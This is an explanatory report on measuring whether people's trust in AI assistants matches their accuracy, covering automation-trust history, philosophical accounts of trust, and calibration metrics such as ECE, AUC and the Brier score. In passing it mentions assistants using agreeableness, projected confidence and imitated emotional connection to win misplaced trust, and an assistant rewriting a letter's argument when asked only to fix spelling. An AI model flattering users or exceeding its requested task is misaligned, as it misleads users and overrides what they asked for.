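# Measuring whether public trust in AI assistants tracks their actual reliability

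## What is being compared when trust is set against reliability?

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions and give advice to the public. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, and most messages to it are requests for information or practical guidance. Some of the answers are wrong. To find out whether people's trust matches how often the answers are right, a researcher has to measure both trust and accuracy and find a way to compare them.

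Suppose a woman asks an assistant ten factual questions over a week, such as the date of a treaty, the boiling point of a solvent, and whether two common medicines can be taken together. She acts on nine of the answers and ignores one. A friend later checks all ten against good reference works and finds that seven were right.

The assistant's *reliability* on these questions is seven in ten. The same system would probably have scored lower on harder questions, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. The friend's reference works supply the *ground truth*, the correct answers established independently of the assistant. The woman did not have the ground truth when she decided what to do. Reliability also differs from *consistency*, which means giving the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong, such as an incorrect date for the treaty.

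Suppose an AI assistant gives a user ten answers, of which seven are right, and she follows nine. Her trust is harder to measure than the assistant's accuracy. A researcher could ask her beforehand how likely the answers are to be right. If she says 80% on average, that is her *stated trust*, and the *trust–accuracy gap* is ten percentage points, because 70% were right. A researcher could instead infer her trust from what she does. Following an answer is *reliance*, and trust inferred from reliance, or from her not checking the answers, is *behavioural trust*. The twenty-point difference between the share of answers she followed and the share that were right is not a trust–accuracy gap, because reliance depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on trust. Someone who thinks every answer has a 70% chance of being right, and who has nowhere better to look, will sensibly follow all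 ten, while someone asking about medicines may sensibly hold back even at 95%.

The totals also don't show whether the answer she ignored was one of the three wrong ones or one of the seven right ones, because she would have followed nine answers either way.

| | She ignored a wrong answer | She ignored a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong answers followed (*overreliance*) | 2 | 3 |
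| Right answers rejected (*underreliance*) | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1 | 0 |

If the answer she ignored was wrong, she may have some *discrimination*, the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones, though a single rejection could easily be luck. *Calibration* means that her confidence matches, on average, how often answers are right. For example, of the answers to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% turn out right. Someone who gives each of these ten answers a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which three are wrong.

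Even good calibration could be an accident, for example if she says 70% about every machine she uses. Trust is *tracking* reliability only if it differs because reliability differs, and would change if reliability changed. If the company behind the assistant replaces the model with a worse one that gets four in ten questions right, and she still says 70% after months of using it, her earlier match was a coincidence. Ten questions in one week are not enough to establish whether her trust tracks reliability. Comparing people is also difficult, because she and a cousin abroad may both tell a survey that they trust assistants "quite a lot" but mean different things by it. The question would then lack *measurement invariance*, the property of measuring the same thing on the same scale in every group.

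*Trustworthiness* is broader than reliability because it covers all the properties of a system that would justify trusting it for a given purpose, and being right is only one of them. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), the engineer Thomas Sheridan lists statistical reliability alongside usefulness, robustness when the task varies, understandability, and whether the machine signals what it will do next. How much each property matters depends on the job. Reliability is almost all that matters in the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but a buyer may return a working coffee maker because nobody can follow the instructions. Sheridan also complains that writers often confuse a machine's measurable trustworthiness with the trust its user places in it, a distinction that any comparison between trust and reliability needs to preserve.

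### Why more trust is not the goal

If the woman had followed all ten answers, she would have scored higher on a measure of behavioural trust, but whether she would have been better off depends entirely on the tenth answer.

Both kinds of error have occurred in industry. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, opens with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite error when they rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, terms they take from a 1997 paper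 by Parasuraman and Riley. The terms correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance, but they describe a whole way of working with a machine, while researchers can count overreliance and underreliance answer by answer.

Overreliance on an assistant leads people to act on wrong answers, and the result may be a lost quiz or a dangerous dose of medication. With underreliance, people miss good advice and spend time looking elsewhere. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody investigates when someone fails to benefit from something.

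A person can follow a wrong answer without having judged badly, because checking takes effort. Lee and See report the argument that operators who check a machine only occasionally may be sensibly weighing that effort against the chance of a fault, even though they will sometimes miss one. Similarly, a person who uses a very reliable assistant for trivial matters will follow some wrong answers and have little reason to change. Judging whether a count of overreliance is too high therefore requires knowing the stakes and how much effort checking takes.

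Misplaced trust can also sustain itself. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little that could raise their trust. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See describe how two operators who differ only slightly in their inclination to use automation could end up with very different levels of trust, because one switches it on and comes to trust it while the other works by hand and trusts it less and less.

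Their advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) likewise caution researchers against assuming that more trust is better. They point out that a study of which features raise people's trust can easily serve as guidance for building systems that people trust more, whether or not the systems deserve it.

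### From machine operators to calibrated trust

The idea that trust should match a machine's abilities comes from research on people who supervise industrial equipment. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, credits it to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 described calibrated trust as trust that corresponds to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Muir recommended that designers and trainers help operators perceive how trustworthy the machine is, give them realistic expectations of its competence, improve their ability to divide the work between themselves and the machine, and find and correct the particular causes of poor calibration. These recommendations are meant to improve the operator's judgement rather than raise trust across the board.

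Muir and Neville Moray later tested such trust in experiments, published in 1996, in which operators ran a simulated industrial process. The operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the whole system's performance. Trust therefore responded to what the operators could see of the machine, and visible flaws are only a rough guide to how well the system performs.

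Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Intentions and circumstances also affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or trust it moderately but have more confidence in their own manual control. Studies that treat reliance as if it were trust therefore mix trust with these other influences.

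They then separate three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a machine. One is calibration, the overall correspondence between trust and capability. They draw it as a diagonal line on a chart, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. Trust and capability have no common unit on this chart, so nobody can say how far a point lies from the diagonal until both are put on the same scale. The trust–accuracy gap therefore expresses trust as a probability that the assistant is right.

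Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, people trust machines of very different quality about equally. For an assistant, the most demanding test of resolution is whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called "discrimination" in this report.

Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. In several of the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A fault affected trust most strongly at once, but some of the effect faded only gradually, and trust took time to recover after a repair. Trust can therefore reflect how reliable a machine used to be rather than how reliable it is now. A simple model that included this lag accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in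 how much operators relied on the automation.

### Why assistants are harder to calibrate to

An operator in those experiments supervised a few controllers, each with one job. An assistant handles thousands of tasks through the same text box, and its reliability can vary greatly between them. If five of the earlier ten questions were about chemistry and five about medicines, and the assistant got all the chemistry questions right but only two of the others, a steady 70% trust in it would be exactly calibrated overall. That trust would be thirty points too low for chemistry and thirty points too high for medicines, where mistakes are dangerous. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the question of whether people trust AI with "Trust which AI to do what?" Even that may be too coarse for a general assistant, because users have no list of its functions that they could trust to different degrees.

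The system also changes. Companies replace the model behind an assistant every few months, often under the same product name, so what a user has learned about its reliability may be out of date. Older research gives some reason to expect people to adjust slowly. Lee and See cite work in which people who first used a machine when its reliability was low continued to trust and use it less after it had improved. Someone who gave up on an assistant after poor results two years ago could likewise still distrust it, and would not find out whether it had improved without trying it again.

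Assistants usually give wrong answers in the same fluent, assured prose as right ones. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources because brightness was tied to reliability. Fluency is a much weaker cue to reliability, but people respond to it anyway. Lee and See had already collected cases in which trust followed surface features with no obvious link to a system's abilities. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, for instance, the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like speed of response and a listed street address. Writing about speech interfaces in 2004, they also warned that a computer made to act as a conversational partner might lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and so to trust it inappropriately. Jones and colleagues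 now list agreeableness, projected confidence and the imitation of emotional connection among the features of assistants that could produce misplaced trust.

Errors damage trust less when they follow a pattern. A small unpredictable fault hurt operators' trust more than a large constant one, which they could learn to work around. Jones and colleagues describe language models' performance as often inconsistent and unpredictable, which makes their errors difficult to work around.

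Jones and colleagues observe that earlier experiments on advice mostly used narrow formats, such as a number or a choice between two options, and that open conversation could make calibration better or worse. In conversation, a user can ask for reasons, notice a contradiction and learn something about the adviser's competence, but can also fall for rhetoric. In the experiments Jones and colleagues ran, people came to rely more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Outside a laboratory, users often don't get that feedback. Someone given the wrong date for a treaty may never learn of the error, whereas a pump operator can detect a failure from the level in the tank.

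Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that much of what people ask assistants may have no correct answer against which to judge the advice. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool's accuracy about the distance does not tell us whether the hiker decided well. Calibration, they argue, requires a known correct answer and a stable standard for judging the advice. Both were usually available in industrial automation but are often missing when people seek advice about a career or a marriage. A long exchange with an assistant may also change what the person wants, and therefore the standard for judging the advice.

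Benk and Sokol do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, and their objection does not affect the treaty and solvent examples. It does limit what a reliability figure can cover. A score of seven out of ten describes only questions that somebody was able to mark, and anyone who applies it to advice nobody can mark is guessing.

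## Is trusting an assistant the same as judging it reliable?

Measuring the trust–accuracy gap means treating trust as an estimate of how likely an assistant is to be right. Many philosophers would deny that such an estimate is trust, because someone can be sure that an alarm clock will ring, or that a rival will act out of spite, without trusting either in the full sense.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about what the extra part is. This disagreement affects measurement, because people who answer "How far do you trust ChatGPT?" may mean any of these kinds of trust.

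### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. They relied on his habits, not his goodwill, so if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food at the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards.

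An assistant has something like habits, but few people in this debate would credit it with goodwill. A user who expects seven right answers in ten because that has been the rate so far is in the same position as Kant's neighbours. But Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and a later paper, *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, criticises most of the literature for ignoring the milder option. Users who would find it absurd to say that a chatbot had betrayed them might still say that it had let them down.

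Baier also analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with a particular thing. The trusted person has limited discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. An assistant that rewrites the argument of a letter when the user asked only for corrected spelling fails in a similar way even if every new sentence is true, so a count of correct answers would miss the failure.

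It is doubtful that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Patients can trust a doctor for being professional without expecting any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

In 2002, Russell Hardin proposed self-interest as the motive for trustworthiness instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going, so they treat the other person's interests as part of their own. Trust is appropriate when somebody can reasonably expect this. Evidence can count for or against such an expectation, which makes Hardin's version easier to check than Baier's. With an assistant, the interests belong to the company that sells it. A company that wants subscribers to stay has a reason to make the answers correct, but it may also have a reason to make them flattering.

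The encyclopedia's objection to Hardin's theory uses the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable and has an interest in keeping the relationship going, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's theory therefore seems to describe reliability but not trustworthiness. The distinction hardly matters when someone asks an assistant for the boiling point of a solvent, but it may matter when someone tells it about a divorce.

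Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in work from 2014 and 2019, leaves out motives. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will. Her example is a partner who has come to count on her cooking dinner every night. He knows that she never committed to this, so he has no reason to feel betrayed if she stops. Distrust means believing that somebody has a commitment and not relying on them to meet it, so declining to ask a busy colleague for help isn't distrust.

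Hawley allows commitments to be implicit, or to come with a role, so people can disagree about which commitments apply to an assistant. Suppose a company advertises its assistant for health questions, but its terms of use tell customers not to rely on the answers. Two users could agree that the assistant is right 90% of the time and still disagree about whether the company has wronged them when the assistant makes a mistake. There are also counterexamples to Hawley's view. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes a shipwrecked sailor in the water who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed even though they had met their commitment.

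Onora O'Neill is more concerned with where people place their trust than with what trust consists of. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) writes that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. In a talk the same year, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, her example of too much trust was the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to refuse trust intelligently as well as to give it, and the political scientist Pippa Norris draws a similar distinction for citizens and their governments. An accuracy score doesn't capture honesty. If two assistants each get seven answers in ten right, but only one marks its three wrong answers as doubtful, most people would be better off with that one.

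O'Neill also distinguishes judging that someone is reliable from placing trust in them. In a passage from her 2002 book on bioethics, quoted in Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), she expects competent people with the same evidence to reach similar judgements of reliability, but not to place their trust alike. People sometimes sign peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before. Suppose two users see the same hundred marked answers, and one reports 60% trust while the other reports 90%. At least one user is wrong if the figures are estimates of accuracy, but both may be sensible if the figures express willingness to depend on the assistant. A researcher can't tell which of these the users meant unless the question makes it clear.

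### Can anyone trust a machine?

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The main theories of trust share three conditions: the person is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it fails. AI can meet all three. Theories like Baier's also require the other party to act from goodwill, and normative theories require it to be answerable for what it ought to do. Ryan argues that AI meets neither requirement, because it has no feelings that could respond to a user's dependence and cannot sensibly be held responsible. AI satisfies only the "rational" theory, which treats trust as a prediction from past conduct, and Ryan classes such predictions as reliance rather than trust.

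Ryan discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light, although the passenger's wife needs to get to a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's program left it no alternative. Ryan also has a practical worry that if people describe the machine as the trustworthy party, the companies that build and use it may escape responsibility for the harm it does.

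Ryan's treatment of the rational theory is a weak point in his argument. He rejects the theory because it ignores motives and has no place for betrayal, but its defenders never accepted those as tests of trust. He does try to show that leaving them out has odd results, such as that women could trust a sexist employer who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions. Some readers will find that odd, but others will say that the women rightly trust him to behave.

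Other philosophers have tried to extend the concept of trust to machines. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that robots can appear to people as something like another person, and that this is enough for "quasi trust". Ryan replies that quasi trust is misplaced trust. He may be right, but researchers would still have reason to measure it, because misplaced trust is one of the things they want to count. Tavani and Jeff Buechner point out that people trust mixed networks of humans and software, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan answers that users trust the company and merely rely on its website. If so, people who answer a survey about trust in ChatGPT may partly be judging OpenAI, the company that makes it.

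In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen makes a more direct challenge, arguing that people trust ropes, phones, search engines and the ground. In Nguyen's sense, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Novice climbers may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry halfway up the wall. They already rely on the rope, but they trust it only once the worry has gone, which may take many practice falls. After a driver swerved and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and judged their goodwill no differently, but could no longer drive without suspicion.

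A rope has no motives, so the feeling of betrayal when it fails still needs explaining. Nguyen argues that people build trusted things into their own thinking and acting, so a failing phone can provoke the same sharp reaction as a failing memory. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg offers a simpler explanation, that the anger is aimed at the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber who wonders about an old rope is asking about that rope and its history of use, whatever the manufacturer intended. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also counts objects and the environment among the things people trust. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in persons, and doesn't claim that it replaces the older theories.

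Even if Ryan is right, most of the measurement would stay the same. He recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", and a researcher could compare users' estimates with an assistant's accuracy under that name and get the same figures. Nguyen's theory would require more changes to the measurement, because someone can judge a source fallible and still have an unquestioning attitude toward it. Nguyen gives the example of a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is yet acts on her own memories without hesitation. A user might likewise tell a survey that assistants are often wrong and then copy out the next answer unread.

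Trust in Nguyen's sense, an unquestioning attitude, can also track reliability only loosely. People with this attitude resist small reasons for doubt, which is useful because nobody has time to reconsider everything. They are therefore slow to notice a modest fall in an assistant's accuracy, and their trust can reflect its reliability only when they decide to stop checking its answers or to start checking again.

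### When a match is luck

Unlike Ryan, Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude toward AI systems, because people attribute intentions to them. They define trust as believing that a system will keep to a "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. A contract is whatever the user counts on the system to do, such as answering correctly or keeping data private, and Jacovi and Miller insist that researchers state which contract they mean.

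They then separate warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract could change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a well-designed interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because large budgets tend to pay for both, but someone who trusts a system for its interface would trust it just as much if the model were worse.

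A user's trust can match an assistant's reliability even when she bases it on something else, such as the interface. In an invented example, a rich company's assistant has a polished interface and is right 80% of the time, while a small company's has a plain one and is right 50% of the time. A user puts the chance of a right answer at 80% for the first and 50% for the second, so her trust–accuracy gap is zero for both, and she trusts the more reliable one more. To find out whether her trust depends on reliability or on the interface, a researcher has to swap the models behind the two interfaces.

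| Interface and model | Accuracy | Her trust, if she judges by the interface | Her trust, if she judges by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, strong model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Plain, weak model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Polished, weak model | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Plain, strong model | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Both explanations predict the same answers for the products on sale (the top two rows), so only the swapped versions can show which explanation is right. If she judges by the interface, she will be thirty points too high in one swapped version and thirty points too low in the other, so her average gap across all four versions will be zero. A researcher who reported only that average would find perfect agreement, even though she pays no attention to accuracy.

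Jacovi and Miller propose a way to test whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change the system's trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted. Jacovi and Miller considered methods for this underdeveloped when they wrote. Later experiments have varied accuracy and observed what people do.

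The test requires that users can find out that the system has changed. If they see no marked answers and hear no news of the change, steady trust may only mean that they lack information. They don't need to check the answers themselves, because Jacovi and Miller also accept trust based on expert opinion or published test results, provided that the evaluation depends on how the system performs. Everything else must also stay the same, because if the weaker model answers more slowly, a drop in trust may be a response to the delay.

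Warranted trust can also be badly calibrated, although Jacovi and Miller treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as near equivalents. Suppose an assistant's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, and a user's trust falls from 95% to 80% as a result. Her trust is at least partly warranted because it responds to reliability, but the gap between her trust and the assistant's accuracy has doubled from 15 to 30 points. A study needs to report both how trust responds to changes in reliability and how large the gap is.

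Jacovi and Miller's requirement that trust involve risk rules out some common experiments. They argue that asking people whether they trust a system measures neither trust nor trustworthiness if those people already know the answer or lose nothing by a mistake. They sorted seven sets of language tasks, used by researchers to study explanations of AI decisions, by how much reading each task took and whether an error would harm anyone. Only two or three took substantial reading and involved errors that would cause real harm. The requirement may be too strict for stated trust, since a person can sensibly estimate an assistant's accuracy with nothing at stake. But on their definition such an estimate is a belief about trustworthiness, and it becomes trust only when the person has something to lose.

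### Does a calibration study measure trust?

Benk and Sokol object to how researchers run such tests. Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, they write, but studies measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the AI's predictions. A typical study changes the tool's trustworthiness and then records how much people rely on it.

Researchers who measure only reliance can underestimate or overestimate a change in trust. Suppose an assistant's accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 80% to 60%, and a user notices and lowers her estimate to match. If she would otherwise be guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, she should still follow every answer, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that her trust had not responded to the decline. If she could answer 70% of the questions correctly herself, and couldn't tell which of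 the assistant's answers were wrong, she should go from following every answer to following none. The researchers would then report a collapse in trust, although her estimate had fallen by the same 20 percentage points.

Benk and Sokol make a larger claim, that trust hinders the alignment of people and AI, based on what such studies leave out. Taking a machine's advice is a form of delegating, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. People also follow rules and routines, or move in small steps. The hiker in their example could have waited for the fog to clear, but an experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't allow that choice. Benk and Sokol want people and AI tools to work out together what the goals and options are. They think that focusing on trust skips this stage, because it assumes the only decision left is whether to follow the advice.

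A defender of calibration can accept the complaint about method and fix it by asking people for a probability and recording their reliance separately. Stating the contract also changes the hiker's case. The tool was right about which path was shorter, and trust in it on that point could be warranted. If the hiker took this as a promise of safety, the trust concerned a contract that the tool's makers may never have offered, and a study that asked about distance and safety separately would reveal the mistake. Many open-ended decisions also contain questions with definite answers. Nobody can mark the advice to move abroad as correct, but researchers can check claims about visa rules and tax rates, and a mistake about them could ruin the plan.

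Some researchers have used statistical decision theory to define how much reliance is appropriate. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the person's goals and the best possible choice are already known. They are right, so the approach works only for questions whose answers someone can check.

### What to ask and what to observe

The theories lead to different questions for users and different things to record.

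| Account | What to ask the user | What to observe or check |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | If the answer were wrong, would you feel let down or only disappointed? | Whom the user blames after an error |
| Hardin | Whose interests do you think shape the answers? | What the company gains from right and wrong answers |
| Hawley | What has the company committed itself to getting right? | What the company has in fact promised |
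| O'Neill | On which subjects do you trust it, and on which do you refuse to? | Its reliability, competence and honesty on those subjects |
| Ryan | Are you thinking of the software or of the company? | Whether answers about the two differ |
| Nguyen | Do you still wonder whether its answers are right? | How often the user checks, and what prompts a check |
| Jacovi and Miller | How likely is it to do this particular task correctly, and what do you lose if it doesn't? | Whether trust changes when only the system's ability changes |
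| Benk and Sokol | What else could you do besides taking its advice? | Whether the user considers those alternatives |

One person can score high on some of these and low on others. Suppose a user gives an assistant's answers a 70% chance of being right, never checks them and shrugs at the mistakes. She has no trust in Baier's sense, because mistakes don't make her feel betrayed, but a good deal in Nguyen's, because she doesn't check. If 70% of the answers are right, the gap between her estimate and the assistant's accuracy is zero. Only her probability estimate can be used to calculate that gap. Researchers can still compare feelings of betrayal and habits of checking before and after a change in accuracy, but no particular amount of either is correct for an assistant that is right 70% of the time.

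## How can the match between trust and accuracy be put into numbers?

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two people read all the answers and say how likely each one is to be right. Reader A says 0.8 every time. Reader B says 0.7 for each of the 80 right answers and 0.3 for each of the 20 wrong ones. Only B's ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones, yet A scores better on two common measures.

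To calculate any of these measures, a researcher needs two numbers for each answer. One is p, the reader's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The other is y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

### The trust–accuracy gap

With these two numbers, the formula for the gap is:

gap = p̄ − a

Here p̄ is the reader's average stated probability, and a is the share of answers that are right. Reader A's gap is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Reader B's average is (80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.62, so her gap is −0.18. The minus sign means she trusts the assistant too little on average.

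*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) recounts that Yates had already included this overall bias in a formula for scoring probability forecasts in 1982, under the name "calibration in the large".

The measured gap between trust and reliability is almost never exactly zero, so labeling users as trusting too much or too little requires a tolerance. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built one into a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step, the software subtracted an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A difference above the threshold counted as over-trust, one below minus the threshold as under-trust, and anything in between as well calibrated. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law, where they wanted the most sensitive check.

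Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. Every session began in under-trust, before the user typed anything. The software's starting estimate of the system was 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the users' starting estimates came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. Ding and colleagues attribute the initial under-trust to this mismatch between the two measurements. The thresholds also proved narrow, with 103 of the 144 steps falling outside them. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered the fewest alarms because the gaps between the two estimates were smaller.

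Neither number in that subtraction was simply a probability of being right. The user's estimate depended mostly (about 85% by weight) on whether they accepted the answers, and human observers' judgements affected the system's estimate. A tolerance makes more sense when both numbers concern the same marked questions, and it should then depend on the number of questions. If an assistant's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is four percentage points on 100 questions and about 13 on ten, so a tolerance of 0.06 would mean little after a short session.

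### Calibration at each level of confidence

A calibration curve can reveal errors that cancel out in the gap. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by p and plots the share that were right in each group against the group's average p. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means too much trust. Reader A has a single point, which is on the diagonal. Reader B has one point above it, because the answers she gave 0.7 were all right, and one below it, because the answers she gave 0.3 were all wrong.

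The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The letter k numbers the groups, wₖ is the share of all answers that fall in group k, pₖ is the average probability of being right that the reader gave them, and qₖ is the share of them that were right. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and Σₖ is the sum over the groups. Reader A's ECE is 0. Reader B's is 0.8 × |0.7 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.3 − 0| = 0.30.

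The result depends on how the researcher draws the groups. If all of B's answers went into one group, her ECE would shrink to 0.18, the size of her gap. Very small groups can inflate the ECE instead. Suppose someone gives a slightly different probability for each of ten answers, all close to 0.7, and gets seven right. With one group, the ECE is about 0. With ten groups of one answer each, it is about 0.42, because a single answer can only be 0% or 100% right. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), such choices can make measures of calibration unstable and biased, though less so in large samples.

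*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes a method that avoids arbitrary groups by merging neighbouring levels of confidence whenever the share of right answers falls as confidence rises. If seven of ten answers at 0.6 were right but only five of ten at 0.7, the method would merge them into one group of 20 with 12 right. Careful grouping matters more in studies of trust than in weather forecasting, because studies of trust often collect only a dozen or so judgements from each person.

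### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. The curve in question plots correct acceptances against false ones, but the area has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the reader gave the right one the higher probability, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (H + ½T) / (N₁ × N₀)

N₁ is the number of right answers and N₀ the number of wrong ones, so there are N₁ × N₀ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. H is the number of pairs in which the right answer got the higher probability, and T is the number of ties. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. All of Reader A's pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Reader B gave the right answer the higher probability in every pair, so her AUC is 1. It would still be 1 if she had given the right answers 0.51 and the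 wrong ones 0.50, because the AUC depends only on the order.

Sometimes people only say whether they think an answer is right or wrong. Researchers can then compare the hit rate, the share of right answers that the person calls right, with the false alarm rate, the share of wrong answers that the person calls right. A common summary is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination.

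*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) used these measures in an experiment with 200 people. An AI announced which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether it was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, so always believing it was no better than guessing. In the first ten trials of the ordinary version, the hit rate was 72% and the false alarm rate was 48%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

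Li and Steyvers also calculated an ECE from these yes-or-no judgements. They grouped trials by the AI's stated confidence and compared the AI's accuracy in each group with the share of trials in which participants believed it. But if 70% of the answers in a group are right and a participant has no other clue to which ones, believing them all is sensible and still gives an error of 0.3. This problem was small in their experiment, where an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, but it could be serious with an assistant whose errors are hard to spot.

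### One score for calibration and discrimination

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, and i indexes them. A lower score is better. Reader A is off by 0.2 on 80 answers and by 0.8 on 20, so her score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reader B is off by 0.3 on every answer and scores 0.09. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), calculate a squared error for "right" and another for "wrong" and add the two, which doubles both readers' scores.

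The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who thinks an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right expects a score of 0.16 if she says 0.8, 0.20 if she says 1, and 0.25 if she says 0.5. The ECE lacks this property. Reader B could cut her ECE from 0.30 to 0 by copying Reader A and saying 0.8 for every answer, so a training course that rewarded only a low ECE would encourage her to ignore what she knows.

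In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the proof. If a group of answers all got the same probability pₖ and a share qₖ of them were right, the average squared error in the group is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ², which simplifies to pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ. Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns this into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Added up over the groups, the first term gives the first part of the formula. The second term adds up to a(1 − a) minus the spread of the qₖ around the overall accuracy a, which gives the other two parts.

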